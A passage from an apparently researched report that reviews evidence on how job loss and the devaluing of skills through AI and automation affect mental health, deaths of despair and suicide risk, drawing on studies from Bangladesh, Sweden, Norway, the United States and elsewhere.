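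The result is only limited evidence for Fryer's view. Financial strain was the largest single predictor, but the five latent benefits together may have predicted distress more strongly. Everyone in the sample was also unemployed, so the study shows what distinguishes more distressed unemployed people from less distressed ones, but something else might explain why unemployed people are worse off than people with jobs.

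Paul and colleagues had data on both comparisons from 106 studies. The first column of figures in the table shows how far unemployed people fell short of employed people on each benefit, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. The second shows how much better mental health was for each additional standard deviation of that benefit, with the other five held constant. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of how much each benefit contributes to the gap in mental health between the groups.

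| Benefit | Shortfall among unemployed people | Link with mental health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (manifest) | 0.73 | 0.195 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.126 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.160 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.026 | 0.01 |

Money again has the largest figure of the six, but it accounts for only about 31% of the total. Taken at face value, this means fully replacing the wages of people who lose work to AI would remove about a third of the harm to their mental health.

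The estimate of a third may be too low because people without money cannot afford to go out or join clubs, so some of what looks like the effect of losing social contact or status may be the effect of losing income. Chan and colleagues conclude from European studies that poverty reduces unemployed people's social participation more than the loss of the workplace does. The estimate may also be too high, because depressed people may judge their own finances more harshly than other people would. They may judge their status and sense of purpose more harshly too, so the survey answers may partly reflect depression instead of explaining it. The six benefits together accounted for only 19% of the variation in mental health.

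Temperament accounts for much of the rest, at least in Hoare and Machin's survey of 213 unemployed Australians. The latent benefits alone explained 14% of the variation in distress, but they added nothing significant once Hoare and Machin controlled for self-esteem, a general tendency toward good or bad feelings, satisfaction with being unemployed, commitment to work and financial strain. This is weaker evidence against Jahoda's theory than it may appear, since financial strain and commitment to work together added only 2%. People who tend to feel bad also score high on a distress questionnaire, and unemployment may have caused some of those feelings, so controlling for them could remove part of the effect that Hoare and Machin were looking for.

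*The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023), a larger analysis that pools results on 69,723 people, supports both theories. Differences in money and in every latent benefit except activity together accounted for the whole gap in distress between employed and unemployed people. Money was especially strongly related to life satisfaction, but the same differences accounted for only part of the gap there. So unemployment seems to lower life satisfaction in some way that neither theory covers.

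Most of these studies survey people only once, but Zechmann and colleagues sent questionnaires to unemployed people roughly every four months for about two and a half years. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that those who found jobs became much less distressed and less short of money, and had more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. Because all of these improved together, the study cannot show which of the other changes helped reduce distress.

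### Paid work compared with the same money

An experiment can separate money from work by giving some people a job and others only the pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and whom Bangladeshi law bars from formal employment. They recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and assigned them at random, by camp block, to one of three groups for eight weeks:

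- 165 people received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short survey.
- 165 people received 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering the same survey.
- 415 people received a job that paid 450 taka a week on average. About three days a week, they walked around their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbors were doing. This took around two and a half hours a day.

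The payment of 450 taka a week was substantial, slightly more than the cost of each refugee's food rations. Yet the cash group scored only 0.06 units higher than the first group on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction, and that difference could be due to chance. The workers scored 0.21 units higher than the first group. The contrast was clearest in depression, with symptoms falling by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers and 0.01 in the cash group. Life satisfaction rose by 0.29 standard deviations among the workers and 0.23 in the cash group. After the eight weeks, 66% of the workers were willing to turn down a cash payment to keep working for a while without pay.

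Hussam and colleagues also asked people on how many days in the past week they had thought of hurting themselves or that they would be better off dead. The average was 0.84 days in the first group, 0.11 days lower among the workers and 0.06 days higher among the cash recipients. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment provides good evidence that work relieved depression, but it does not settle whether work reduced suicidal thoughts.

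The job and the cash payments both ended after eight weeks. Fryer could object that neither gave anyone a secure future, but this cannot explain why the workers did better, unless they hoped the job would lead to more work. Hussam and colleagues tested that possibility by giving a random half of the participants a certificate to show to employers. The certificate made no difference to the workers' well-being, and six weeks after the experiment the workers were no more likely than the cash recipients to have work or to expect it.

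The results fit Jahoda's general claim better than they fit her list. Giving workers a calendar of their workdays in advance made no difference, which is slight evidence against the importance of time structure, although the job itself gave every worker some structure. The workers had only a few more conversations than the cash recipients, and the extra ones were on their days off. The clearest change was in how much people thought they were worth to their families. Men with a job ranked themselves 0.12 standard deviations higher within the family than men in the first group, while men who received only cash ranked themselves 0.08 lower. Both figures are imprecise, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Among women, cash raised this ranking about as much as work did.

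This experiment is only indirect evidence about losing work to AI. The refugees gained a light, respectable, part-time job after a long period of idleness, and losing a job may not have the opposite effect of gaining one. Hussam and colleagues also warn against assuming the effect would be the same size elsewhere. But the experiment shows that people who want work and cannot get it may benefit far more from a job than from the same amount of money, even when they are very poor.

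### People who already live without paid work

Chan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who live without an ordinary job or do not need one, including unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. They asked why some of these people do well and others badly. They chose the studies by judgment, without a fixed protocol, and concluded that three factors matter.

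The first factor is whether people chose to be without work. Retirees are generally satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70% showed little change in well-being, and about 25% declined and then recovered. But between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out of work, and they report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even when researchers control for income and health. Among mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked out of financial need but would rather have been at home.

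Other activities can also provide the latent benefits of work. Volunteering can improve older people's life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and studies have found benefits from as little as one hour a week. Burchell and Wood describe the psychologist Peter Warr's comparison of the benefits of work to vitamins, in which a shortage does harm but more adds nothing beyond a certain point. This would explain why a small amount of volunteering helps. The refugees' job, at seven or eight hours a week, fits the same pattern. The volunteering studies are weaker evidence than the refugee experiment, though, because older people in good health and good spirits are probably more likely to volunteer.

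The third factor is social context, which includes benefits, how many other people are out of work, and how strongly a society expects adults to have a job. The best evidence on expectations comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. A German study found that their life satisfaction rose considerably when they became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A study of several European countries found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age.

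Jahoda's theory does not easily explain the German result, because the new pensioners had no more structure or activity than before. Paul and colleagues' figures raise the same problem. Retirees were 0.70 standard deviations below employed people on the latent benefits combined, about as far below as unemployed people were (0.61). But they had considerably more status than unemployed people and were in a better financial position. Fryer's theory does not easily explain the German result either, since the pensioners were no richer, though a pension is more secure than unemployment benefits and makes it easier to plan.

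Studies of lottery winners are weaker evidence that people value work than Chan and colleagues suggest. Between 85% and 89% of winners kept working, but the average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money, which is not enough for a young person to live on for life. Many Swedish winners also used the money to work shorter hours or take unpaid leave. The American evidence is stronger because the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. But all the winners could still choose to work, so we cannot tell from their behavior how they would have felt if their jobs had disappeared.

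None of the groups in the review is in the same position as a 35-year-old whose occupation disappears because of AI and who receives a secure income for life. Unemployed people did not choose to stop working, but they are usually short of money. Most retirees have a secure income, but they chose to stop, at an age when others approve. People whom circumstances forced to retire come closest, and they do worse than other retirees on similar incomes. This suggests that losing work to AI would still cause some harm even if people kept a secure income. The inference is uncertain because illness forces many of these people out of work, and researchers cannot control for it perfectly.

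Dependent spouses show the risk of relying on someone else for income. Women who divorce after 50 lose 45% of their standard of living on average, against 21% for men, partly because many of them gave up paid work to raise children. Chan and colleagues infer that people who depend on payments from the state, or from whoever controls the AI systems, could be equally exposed if those payments stopped. This supports Fryer's point about control, because the amount of money matters less if someone else can withdraw it.

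Chan and colleagues also conclude that a universal basic income falls significantly short of what people would need. They reviewed no trials of basic income, reasoning that most participants still work or need to. Their conclusion is inferred from evidence on retirees, spouses and unemployed people, so trials of basic income could overturn it. They also acknowledge that this evidence comes from societies where adults are expected to work, and that the expectation might weaken if AI displaced much of the population. If AI displaced only some workers, the expectation would probably survive, and those workers would be in much the same position as unemployed people today.

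In some studies of daily mood cited in the review, unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as employed people do, while rating their lives as a whole much lower. This contrasts with Jahoda's claim, quoted in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, that unemployed people do not enjoy their leisure. Many people dislike much of their working day, and unemployed people can spend those hours on things they prefer. A survey that asked people displaced by AI only how they felt yesterday could therefore miss harm. Steady mood also does not mean good mental health, which the review finds declines after involuntary job loss.

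### From distress to suicide

Many people are distressed after losing a job, but very few of them die by suicide. A theory of why unemployment makes people unhappy therefore explains little about why some unemployed people die by suicide and most don't. The psychologists Thomas Joiner and Rory O'Connor have each proposed a theory of suicide that could explain this difference, although neither designed his theory to explain suicide after job loss.

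According to Joiner's interpersonal theory (2005), people come to want to die when they feel that they do not belong and that they are a burden to others, and see no prospect of either feeling changing. Joiner treats the feeling of being a burden as mistaken, and the person's family would usually disagree with it. Most people who want to die never attempt suicide, because acting on the wish also requires a capability that most people do not have.

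Losing a job can contribute to both feelings. A person loses daily contact with colleagues, and someone who used to pay most of the household's bills may feel like a burden to the family. If AI took the job but the income continued, Joiner's theory would predict less risk, since the household would not be poorer. But the feeling of being a burden might not disappear. In the experiment with refugees, men who received only cash did not think they were any more valuable to their families. However, Hussam and colleagues did not ask whether participants felt like a burden, and people can rank themselves low within the family without feeling that way.

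In O'Connor's 2011 theory, people who feel defeated or humiliated may come to feel trapped by their circumstances or their own thoughts, and feeling trapped can lead to suicidal thoughts. Support from other people and hopes for the future make each step less likely. Different factors influence whether someone acts on suicidal thoughts. If O'Connor is right, job loss could lead to more suicidal thoughts without a matching rise in deaths.

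On this theory, a continued income should reduce the risk because money gives people ways to escape their situation, such as retraining or moving to another city. The income would help less if a person saw no way to return to the only work they knew. The closure studies cannot test either theory, because registers record deaths and hospital stays but not whether people felt trapped or burdensome.

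Interviews can at least show whether people describe their experience in these terms. *Feelings of entrapment and powerlessness link job uncertainty to suicidality* (Hedrih, 2026) summarizes a study in which Nicola Cogan and colleagues interviewed 24 adults in Scotland about insecure work, money and suicidal thoughts or behavior. The participants were on low pay or zero-hours contracts, did gig work, had been looking for a job for a long time or had claimed Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. Sixteen were men, and the average age was 30.

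Many of them described a vicious cycle in which worry about food and housing damaged their mental health, and poor mental health then made it harder to improve their finances. They also spoke of feeling trapped and powerless, as O'Connor's theory would predict, and inadequate because of the stigma of being short of money. These accounts make it hard to separate Fryer's explanation from Jahoda's, because people lost money, control and self-respect together.

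Interviews like these can show how people make sense of what happened to them and suggest causes that a questionnaire would miss. They cannot show how common the experience is, or that insecure work caused the suicidal thoughts. Cogan and colleagues interviewed nobody who had insecure work but no suicidal thoughts, so their study cannot show whether feeling trapped distinguishes insecure workers who have suicidal thoughts from those who don't. They also excluded people who were suicidal at the time, who were at the highest risk, and participants mostly recalled events from more than six months earlier. The study was not about AI.

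Many of the participants said that hope and the support of friends, family or others had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. For many, asking for help was a turning point, after which they felt more in control of their circumstances.

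## When skills lose value but the job remains

If AI makes people's skills cheaper before it makes them redundant, many may keep their jobs but earn less, like an illustrator who keeps all her clients at half her old fee. Studies of plant closures and long-term unemployment cover people without jobs, so the closest evidence comes from studies of occupations that shrank over decades and of workers who feared for jobs they still held.

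### Swedish occupations that shrank

Hernnäs (2024), in *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline*, asked whether people who started out in an occupation that later declined died earlier than similar people in other occupations. The main sample is 875,101 people aged 25 to 36 who had a job in Sweden in November 1985. An occupation counted as declining if its employment later fell by more than 25%, as happened to telephone switchboard operators, data entry operators and typesetters. Hernnäs recorded every death in the sample from 1986 to 2015. The oldest people were in their mid-sixties by the end of that period, so these were early deaths.

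People in declining occupations had less education on average and were more often men and factory workers, all of which could affect their health. Hernnäs adjusted for age, sex, education, earnings, industry and the death rate in each occupation between 1961 and 1985. Hernnäs also adjusted for the US government's 1986 forecasts of which occupations would grow or shrink, so the results mostly reflect declines that few people expected. As a check, Hernnäs looked at people who had worked in the same occupations in 1960, long before the decline. They were no more likely to die over the next 25 years than people in other occupations, and the men were, if anything, less likely to.

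Swedish data also make it hard to tell which occupations shrank. In the mid-1990s, Sweden's statistical agency replaced its list of about 1,400 occupations with a list of 355, partly because many of the old ones were disappearing. Hernnäs therefore used American data as an instrumental variable. A Swedish switchboard operator counted as exposed if the number of switchboard operators in the United States fell by more than 25%. The same technologies and foreign competition affected both countries, and it is hard to see how American employment could affect a Swedish worker's health in any other way.

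This method gives two estimates. The reduced form compares Swedish workers whose occupations declined in the United States with all the others. It shows an increase of 0.32 percentage points in the risk of dying within the thirty years, about 6% of the sample average of 5.8%. But an occupation's decline in the United States made its decline in Sweden only 30 percentage points more likely, so the reduced form dilutes the effect by including many people whose occupation in Sweden held up. The instrumental estimate corrects for this by dividing 0.32 by 0.30, which gives an increase of about 1.1 points. The published version, *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline* (Hernnäs, 2026), reports effects of 6% to 19% of average mortality.

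The same calculation explains the large figures for women. Hernnäs grouped deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide, which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton call deaths of despair. The reduced form shows an increase of 0.20 percentage points among women, or 38% of their average. Women in occupations that had declined in the US were 28 percentage points more likely to be in a declining occupation in Sweden. Dividing 0.20 by 0.28 gives an estimated effect of 0.71 points, or 137% of the average.

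| Cause of death among women | Share of women who died, 1986–2015 | Increase, reduced form | Increase, instrumental estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, drugs or suicide | 0.52% | 0.20 points (38%) | 0.71 points (137%) |
| Alcohol | 0.28% | 0.11 points (39%) | 0.38 points (136%) |
| Drugs | 0.19% | 0.11 points (58%) | 0.40 points (211%) |
| Suicide | 0.22% | 0.06 points (28%) | 0.22 points (100%) |

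The separate causes add up to more than the combined figure because a death certificate can list several causes.

For a woman whose occupation actually declined, 38% is probably too low and 137% too high. Hernnäs suggests that the instrumental estimate is higher because workers whose occupations declined in both countries were worse off than those whose occupations declined only in Sweden. But errors in the Swedish data could also inflate it. If those data mislabel some occupations, American decline will predict the Swedish label less well than it predicts actual decline, so the 28 points in the calculation will be too few and dividing by them will give too large a result. Some of the harm may also have fallen on women whose occupations shrank by 20%, which the study does not count as a decline. It seems best to treat the two figures as rough lower and upper limits, each with its own margin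 of error.

The lower and upper limits of the estimate are about 7 and 24 additional deaths from alcohol, drugs or suicide a year for every 100,000 women. Even at the upper limit, almost 99 in 100 of these women did not die from these causes during the thirty years.

The evidence on suicide alone is much weaker. For women, the interval around the reduced-form increase runs from almost exactly zero to 0.12 points, and the interval around the instrumental estimate includes zero. When Hernnäs adjusted for individual characteristics but not for occupation and industry, the increase was about a third as large and could easily have been due to chance. Hernnäs concludes that all three causes contributed to the rise, but the data are clear only for alcohol and drugs. About 27,000 of the women worked in occupations that declined in the United States, so an increase of 0.06 points means about 17 additional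 suicides in thirty years.

For men and women together, suicide rose by 0.02 percentage points against an average of 0.39%, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07. The interval is compatible with no effect or with an increase of nearly a fifth. Among men, deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide combined ("deaths of despair") hardly rose, while deaths from cardiovascular disease rose by about 7%. The difference between men and women in deaths of despair could be due to chance, so the study does not show that occupational decline puts women at greater risk of these deaths than men. Hernnäs could not study non-fatal self-harm because the hospital data did not include it.

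The effects were concentrated among young workers. People aged 37 or over in 1985 showed no clear increase in mortality after full adjustment, perhaps because many retired before most of the decline happened.

### Did the harm reach people who kept working?

In an earlier study, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Hernnäs and colleagues estimated that occupational decline reduced these workers' average earnings between 1986 and 2013 by no more than 2% to 5%. The lowest-paid workers in each occupation lost up to 8% to 11%. Their mortality also rose the most, by about 33% on the instrumental estimate, more than twice the increase for workers in the middle of the pay range.

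This pattern fits Fryer's view that money matters most, but it does not rule out Jahoda's. Hernnäs points out that a car factory assembler may identify strongly with the job and feel less valued after becoming a shop assistant or taxi driver, even on similar pay. The lowest-paid workers may also have had the most trouble finding another occupation, and so lost more status as well as more money.

Hernnäs divides the raw gap in deaths between declining and other occupations, which is 1.63 percentage points, into three parts. About 65% came from a higher death rate among people who had been employed the year before, 25% from a greater chance of being out of work, and 10% from a larger rise in risk among those who were out of work. But the adjustments reduce the gap to 0.32 points, so most of it reflects the kind of people who worked in these occupations rather than the decline. The 65% is therefore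 weak evidence that the decline harmed people who still had jobs.

Someone who had a job the year before death may have lost an earlier one. Over thirty years, a typesetter might take a pay cut, lose the job, retrain and end up driving a van. The Swedish estimates cover everything that followed from starting out in an occupation that later declined, so they cannot isolate the effect of skills losing value. They do suggest that an occupation's slow decline can shorten workers' lives even in a country with strong unions, cheap health care and government retraining programs.

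### Routine jobs in Norway

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, estimated the risk of job loss from the tasks people did at work instead of from what later happened to their occupation. Their index adds an occupation's scores for routine manual and routine mental tasks and subtracts its scores for non-routine tasks. Machines and foreign suppliers tend to take over routine work first, so a high score indicates a high risk of losing work to them. The study tracked deaths through 2019 among 792,416 Norwegians who were employed in 2003 and aged 33 to 52.

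After adjusting for age, education, marital status and whether people had children, each additional standard deviation of routine work was associated with 2.4 more deaths per 1,000 men and 1.3 more per 1,000 women, or 6.7% and 5.5% of the averages. Without those adjustments, the increases were 4.4 and 3.3 deaths per 1,000, so much of the raw association came from differences between the people who did routine and non-routine work.

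Family background could explain some of the rest, so the researchers also compared brothers with brothers and sisters with sisters. Siblings share many of their genes and much of their upbringing, which no register records. A man in more routine work than his brother still had a higher risk of death, by the same 2.4 per 1,000 per standard deviation. Among sisters the increase was 1.4, but its interval ran from −0.1 to 2.9. The comparison does not account for differences between siblings, for example if the healthier brother was more likely to become an engineer.

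The routine work itself may also have been bad for people, whether or not machines threatened it. Such jobs often give workers little control, which Magnusson Hanson and colleagues linked to a slightly higher risk of suicide (1.11), though they rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. Hernnäs partly dealt with this problem by adjusting for earlier death rates in each occupation, but the Norwegian researchers did not.

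The researchers repeated the analysis with Frey and Osborne's index, which estimates which occupations machine learning could automate, much as researchers now estimate AI exposure. The results for men were similar, but the association for women almost disappeared after they adjusted for individual characteristics.

The study covered deaths from all causes, so it provides no direct evidence on suicide. In Sweden, suicide accounted for only about 0.02 points of the 0.32-point increase in mortality. If the share was similar in Norway, most of the additional deaths there had other causes.

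### Fear of losing a job

A worker can fear losing a job for years without ever losing it. The review by Magnusson Hanson and colleagues reports a relative risk of suicide among people with insecure jobs of 1.64 (interval 1.36 to 1.96) in its abstract but 2.10 (1.50 to 2.94) in its results section. Both figures are supposed to combine the same three studies.

| Study | Measure of insecurity | People | Ratio |
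|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Concern about work prospects | 120 | 5.90 (3.02–11.53) |
| Sweden | Threat of dismissal | 65,571 | 1.49 (1.01–2.20) |
| China | A mixture of events at work | 177 | 1.46 |

Pooling the three studies by inverse variance, with the Chinese study's precision estimated from its published P-value, gives about 1.76. Leaving out the Chinese study gives 2.11, almost exactly the higher figure, so the reviewers may have left it out by mistake in one place.

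None of these averages means very much, because the studies measured different things and the Hungarian ratio is four times the Swedish one, a difference too large to be due to chance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They marked it down for the varied measures, then up for the large effect. But the Hungarian result makes the effect look large, and it comes from the smallest study.

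The Swedish cohort is therefore the best evidence available. Blomqvist, Virtanen and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived job insecurity and risk of suicide and suicide attempts*, used surveys from 1991 to 2003 that asked workers once whether they were under threat of temporary or permanent dismissal. About 13% said yes. The researchers followed everyone until 2016, an average of 19 years. In that time, 33 of the 8,629 workers under threat died by suicide, as did 137 of the other 56,942. If the hazard ratio of 1.49 is right, about 11 of the 33 deaths were additional, or roughly 7 a year per 100,000 workers under threat.

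Depression could explain this result. Depressed people tend to expect the worst, so they may be more likely to believe their employer is about to dismiss them, and they also have a higher risk of suicide. The survey question reduces this problem by asking about a threat rather than worry. Still, a depressed worker might interpret a vague announcement as a threat when a colleague would not.

Blomqvist and colleagues tested the depression explanation by adjusting for earlier poor mental health, which they defined as a recorded psychiatric diagnosis or feeling tired or listless every day. The ratio fell only slightly, from 1.49 to 1.46, although the interval now just included 1. This is some evidence against it, but many depressed people never see a specialist and would have no recorded diagnosis.

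The results on suicide attempts also suggest that hidden depression does not explain the findings. Depression raises the risk of attempts, so if it were the explanation, we would expect more attempts among workers who felt under threat. The cohort had 896 attempts, many more than deaths, yet these workers attempted suicide practically no more often than the others. But the same result also weakens the case that insecurity causes suicide through distress, because distress should lead to more attempts too. The excess of deaths could be partly due to chance.

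The ratio was higher, at 1.93, over the first ten years of follow-up. We would expect this if insecurity did harm that later faded, but depression already present at the time of the survey would also do most of its harm in the early years. Some of the threatened workers presumably lost their jobs soon after the survey, so the ratio may partly reflect the effect of job loss.

A later study suggests that temperament matters a lot, at least for thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In *Suicidal ideation and thoughts of self-harm during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Blomqvist, Westerlund and Magnusson Hanson (2024) surveyed 1,558 Swedes who had been working before the pandemic and adjusted for personality, including neuroticism, a lasting tendency toward worry and low mood.

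| Experience during the pandemic | Odds ratio for thoughts of suicide or self-harm | After adjusting for personality |
|---|---|---|
| Lost job | 3.70 (1.79–7.63) | 4.78 (1.92–11.93) |
| Kept job at a workplace that cut staff | 2.41 (1.24–4.70) | 2.28 (1.05–4.96) |
| Felt less secure, with no job cuts | 2.77 (1.15–6.67) | 1.97 (0.61–6.30) |
| Furloughed | 0.76 (0.27–2.12) | 0.87 (0.23–3.28) |

Adjusting for personality lowered the ratio more for people who felt less secure than for people whose workplace had cut staff. This makes sense, because a tendency to worry can make people feel insecure for no reason but cannot cause layoffs. The difference is not conclusive, since only 72 of the 2,349 survey responses came from people who felt less secure although their workplace had not cut staff. The adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, because people who are frightened about their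 jobs may describe themselves as more anxious in general.

The staff-cut result is more useful for thinking about AI. Workers who kept their jobs while colleagues lost theirs reported suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm more often than workers in stable jobs. Staff cuts and similar events are the best way to separate fear of job loss from the depression that can cause it, because they do not depend on the worker's mood.

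Furloughed workers had shorter hours and lower pay but, like the illustrator, kept their jobs. They were no more likely than workers in stable jobs to have such thoughts, although the interval is wide enough to allow for a doubling. A furlough was also temporary and did not imply that the worker's skills were worth less. An illustrator whose clients now pay half may reasonably expect never to earn the old fee again.

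### Losing out to a machine or to a person

How people interpret the loss may matter as much as how much money they lose. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to compare being replaced by a robot or software with being replaced by another person. People tended to prefer human replacements when they thought about workers in general, but a machine when they thought about losing their own job.

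The researchers tested the explanation that people judge their own worth by comparing themselves with other people. If an employer replaces a translator with another translator, she may conclude that the other one is better. Losing to software is less of a personal defeat, because few people measure themselves against software. But participants also saw a robot as a greater threat to their economic future than a human replacement. In its account of the research, the Rotterdam School of Management explained that a human rival's advantage may be temporary, whereas people may see a machine's advantage as permanent.

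According to Big Think, the researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon, and found the same preference for being replaced by a robot rather than a person.

Fuchs concluded in a 2019 announcement from the Technical University of Munich that people who lose their jobs to robots need less help with self-esteem than other unemployed people and more help learning new skills. This advice depends on there being skills to learn that machines will not soon acquire too, which was easier to assume in 2019 than it is now.

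The researchers did not study self-harm, so it is unclear what these reactions imply for its risk. In O'Connor's theory, humiliation adds to the risk and hope for the future reduces it. Losing work to a machine might therefore reduce the risk by being less humiliating but increase it by leaving less hope. Participants were also mostly reacting to the prospect of replacement, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

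AI may also blur the line between losing work to a person and losing it to a machine. Many illustrators will lose commissions to another illustrator who uses AI to work five times as fast. They might feel both the hurt of losing to a person and the fear that their skills are obsolete. Comparisons with assembly-line robots may also be a poor guide for people whose identity depends on writing or drawing well.

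### Taxi medallions in New York

New York requires every yellow taxi to carry a medallion, a permit that its owner can sell, lease or borrow against. Medallions were valuable because the city limits their number, and many drivers bought one as both a livelihood and a pension. Medallions first sold for $1 million in 2011 and for even more by 2014. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber then took many of the passengers, and within a few years medallions were selling for around $200,000 or less.

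When taxi medallions lost much of their value, the job seemed to remain, because an owner could still drive the same taxi around the same streets. But many owners had borrowed most of the purchase price, so they now owed several times what the medallion was worth, and their fares no longer covered the payments.

The apps were not the only cause. In a 2019 investigation for the *New York Times*, Brian Rosenthal found that lenders helped drive up medallion prices for years by giving drivers loans they had little chance of repaying. Between 2002 and 2014, the price of a medallion rose about fivefold, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Prices would probably have fallen at some point even without Uber.

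Several New York drivers, some of them medallion owners, died by suicide in 2018, and many news reports linked the deaths to debt and competition from ride-hailing apps. Each of these deaths must have had several causes, and a handful of reported deaths cannot show whether the suicide rate among drivers rose. Journalists were also more likely to report a driver's death then than ten years earlier.

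Researchers could separate the effect of debt from that of lost value by comparing owners who bought in the 1980s and had paid off their loans with owners who bought in 2013. Both groups lost the same amount on paper and faced the same competition for passengers. If only the recent buyers' health got worse, debt would be the more likely explanation. This matters for policy because debt is easier to reduce than a lost market is to restore. In 2021, after a hunger strike by drivers, the city agreed to back a plan that cut many of the loans to a fraction of their size.

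Many people borrow to acquire skills, though few can sell those skills the way an owner sells a taxi medallion. A graduate who took out loans to train as a translator still owes the full amount if AI halves translators' earnings.

### Young mathematicians

Doctoral students in mathematics train for years before they know whether anyone will pay them to use their skills. AI systems have recently become very good at mathematical research, so these students can see the value of their skills change before they finish training.

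Some aspiring mathematicians were already worried early in 2026. In February, *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, printed a letter from a young aspiring researcher who feared that AI would soon make researchers useless. A month later, a doctoral student's essay, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), advised others at the same stage not to worry too much, but warned that this advice might be out of date by the time they read it.

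One letter and one essay cannot show how many young mathematicians share the worry or whether it affects their health. But expectations can fall long before employment does, and records of an occupation's decline leave out students who give up on an academic career. Hernnäs's study, for example, includes only people who already had a job in 1985.

Mathematicians may cope better than most. They have skills that other employers have traditionally wanted, and in Sweden the best-paid third of workers in declining occupations had no increase in deaths from alcohol, drugs or suicide. But those workers could move to occupations that were still growing. Mathematicians who want to move into programming or finance may find that AI reduces the value of those skills too.

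## Robots, import competition and factory closures: effects on whole communities

The closest precedent for AI is probably the industrial robot, which took over factory tasks while the firms stayed in business. When a town loses industrial jobs, people who never worked in the factory can suffer too, as shops lose customers, suppliers dismiss staff and school leavers find fewer openings. Studies of displaced workers miss most of these effects, so economists and public health researchers also compare death rates between whole places. These comparisons provide good evidence that losing industrial jobs raised drug deaths in the United States, but much weaker evidence on suicide.

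### Robots in American counties

O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, estimated how robots affected death rates among working-age Americans between 1993 and 2007. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts robots only by country and industry, so the researchers estimated each county's exposure using a method developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

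For each industry, the method multiplies the growth in robots per 1,000 workers by the share of local workers who were in that industry before most of the robots arrived, then adds up the results. Suppose 10% of a county's workers make cars, 20% make plastics and the rest work in industries without robots. If car makers across the country add eight robots per 1,000 workers and plastics firms add one, the county's exposure rises by 0.10 × 8 + 0.20 × 1, or one robot per 1,000 workers.

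American firms may have bought robots for reasons related to local health, for example because many workers were too ill to hire. To avoid this problem, the method uses the growth of robots in the same industries in Europe as an instrumental variable. European car makers bought robots because the technology had improved, not because of the health of workers in Ohio. The method is still valid only if nothing else in these years affected health more in car-making counties than elsewhere.

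According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one more robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight additional deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and about four per 100,000 women of that age. The national average rose by about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period. In 2000, about 540 per 100,000 American men in this age group died, and about 310 per 100,000 women, so the increases were around 1.5% and 1.3%. These figures cover deaths from all causes. O'Brien and colleagues found evidence of increases in deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and cardiovascular disease, with different patterns by age and sex.

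*Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, a brief by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien on the same research, reports that overdose deaths rose among both men and women. The rise was especially large in manufacturing counties, the quarter of counties where manufacturing employed the largest share of residents. The effects were largest among men aged 30 to 44 and 45 to 54 in those counties, and suicide also rose significantly in these two groups. The brief reports no rise in suicide among women.

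The suicide result needs some caution because the researchers tested several causes of death in several age groups of each sex, and with dozens of comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance. Chance is a somewhat less likely explanation here because the rise appeared in two neighboring age groups of men, in the counties where robots replaced the most work, and men in those groups also had more overdose deaths.

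The researchers also estimated that robots could account for 12% of the rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007. Penn LDI's summary describes this as a 12% increase in overdose deaths, which would be equivalent only if deaths had exactly doubled. The share was higher in manufacturing counties, at nearly one in five for men in their prime working years and one in ten for women, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths*.

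Robots also led more people to apply for disability benefits, but the number receiving them did not rise, because most of the additional applicants did not qualify. The effects on suicide and overdose among middle-aged men were smaller in states with more generous safety nets.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, used much the same method to compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, over a later period, 2005 to 2011. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers, or 16%. But people also reported about half a day more of poor mental health per month, a rise of 15%, and deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5%.

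The 10.5% figure for drug and alcohol deaths may be unreliable, because Gihleb and colleagues give the average rate of these deaths as 390.6 per 100,000 people. That is nearly half the US death rate from all causes, while drugs and alcohol directly caused only about 20 deaths per 100,000 in those years. The 10.5% still holds if they only used the wrong scale, but it is weak evidence about drugs and alcohol if they counted deaths from many other causes.

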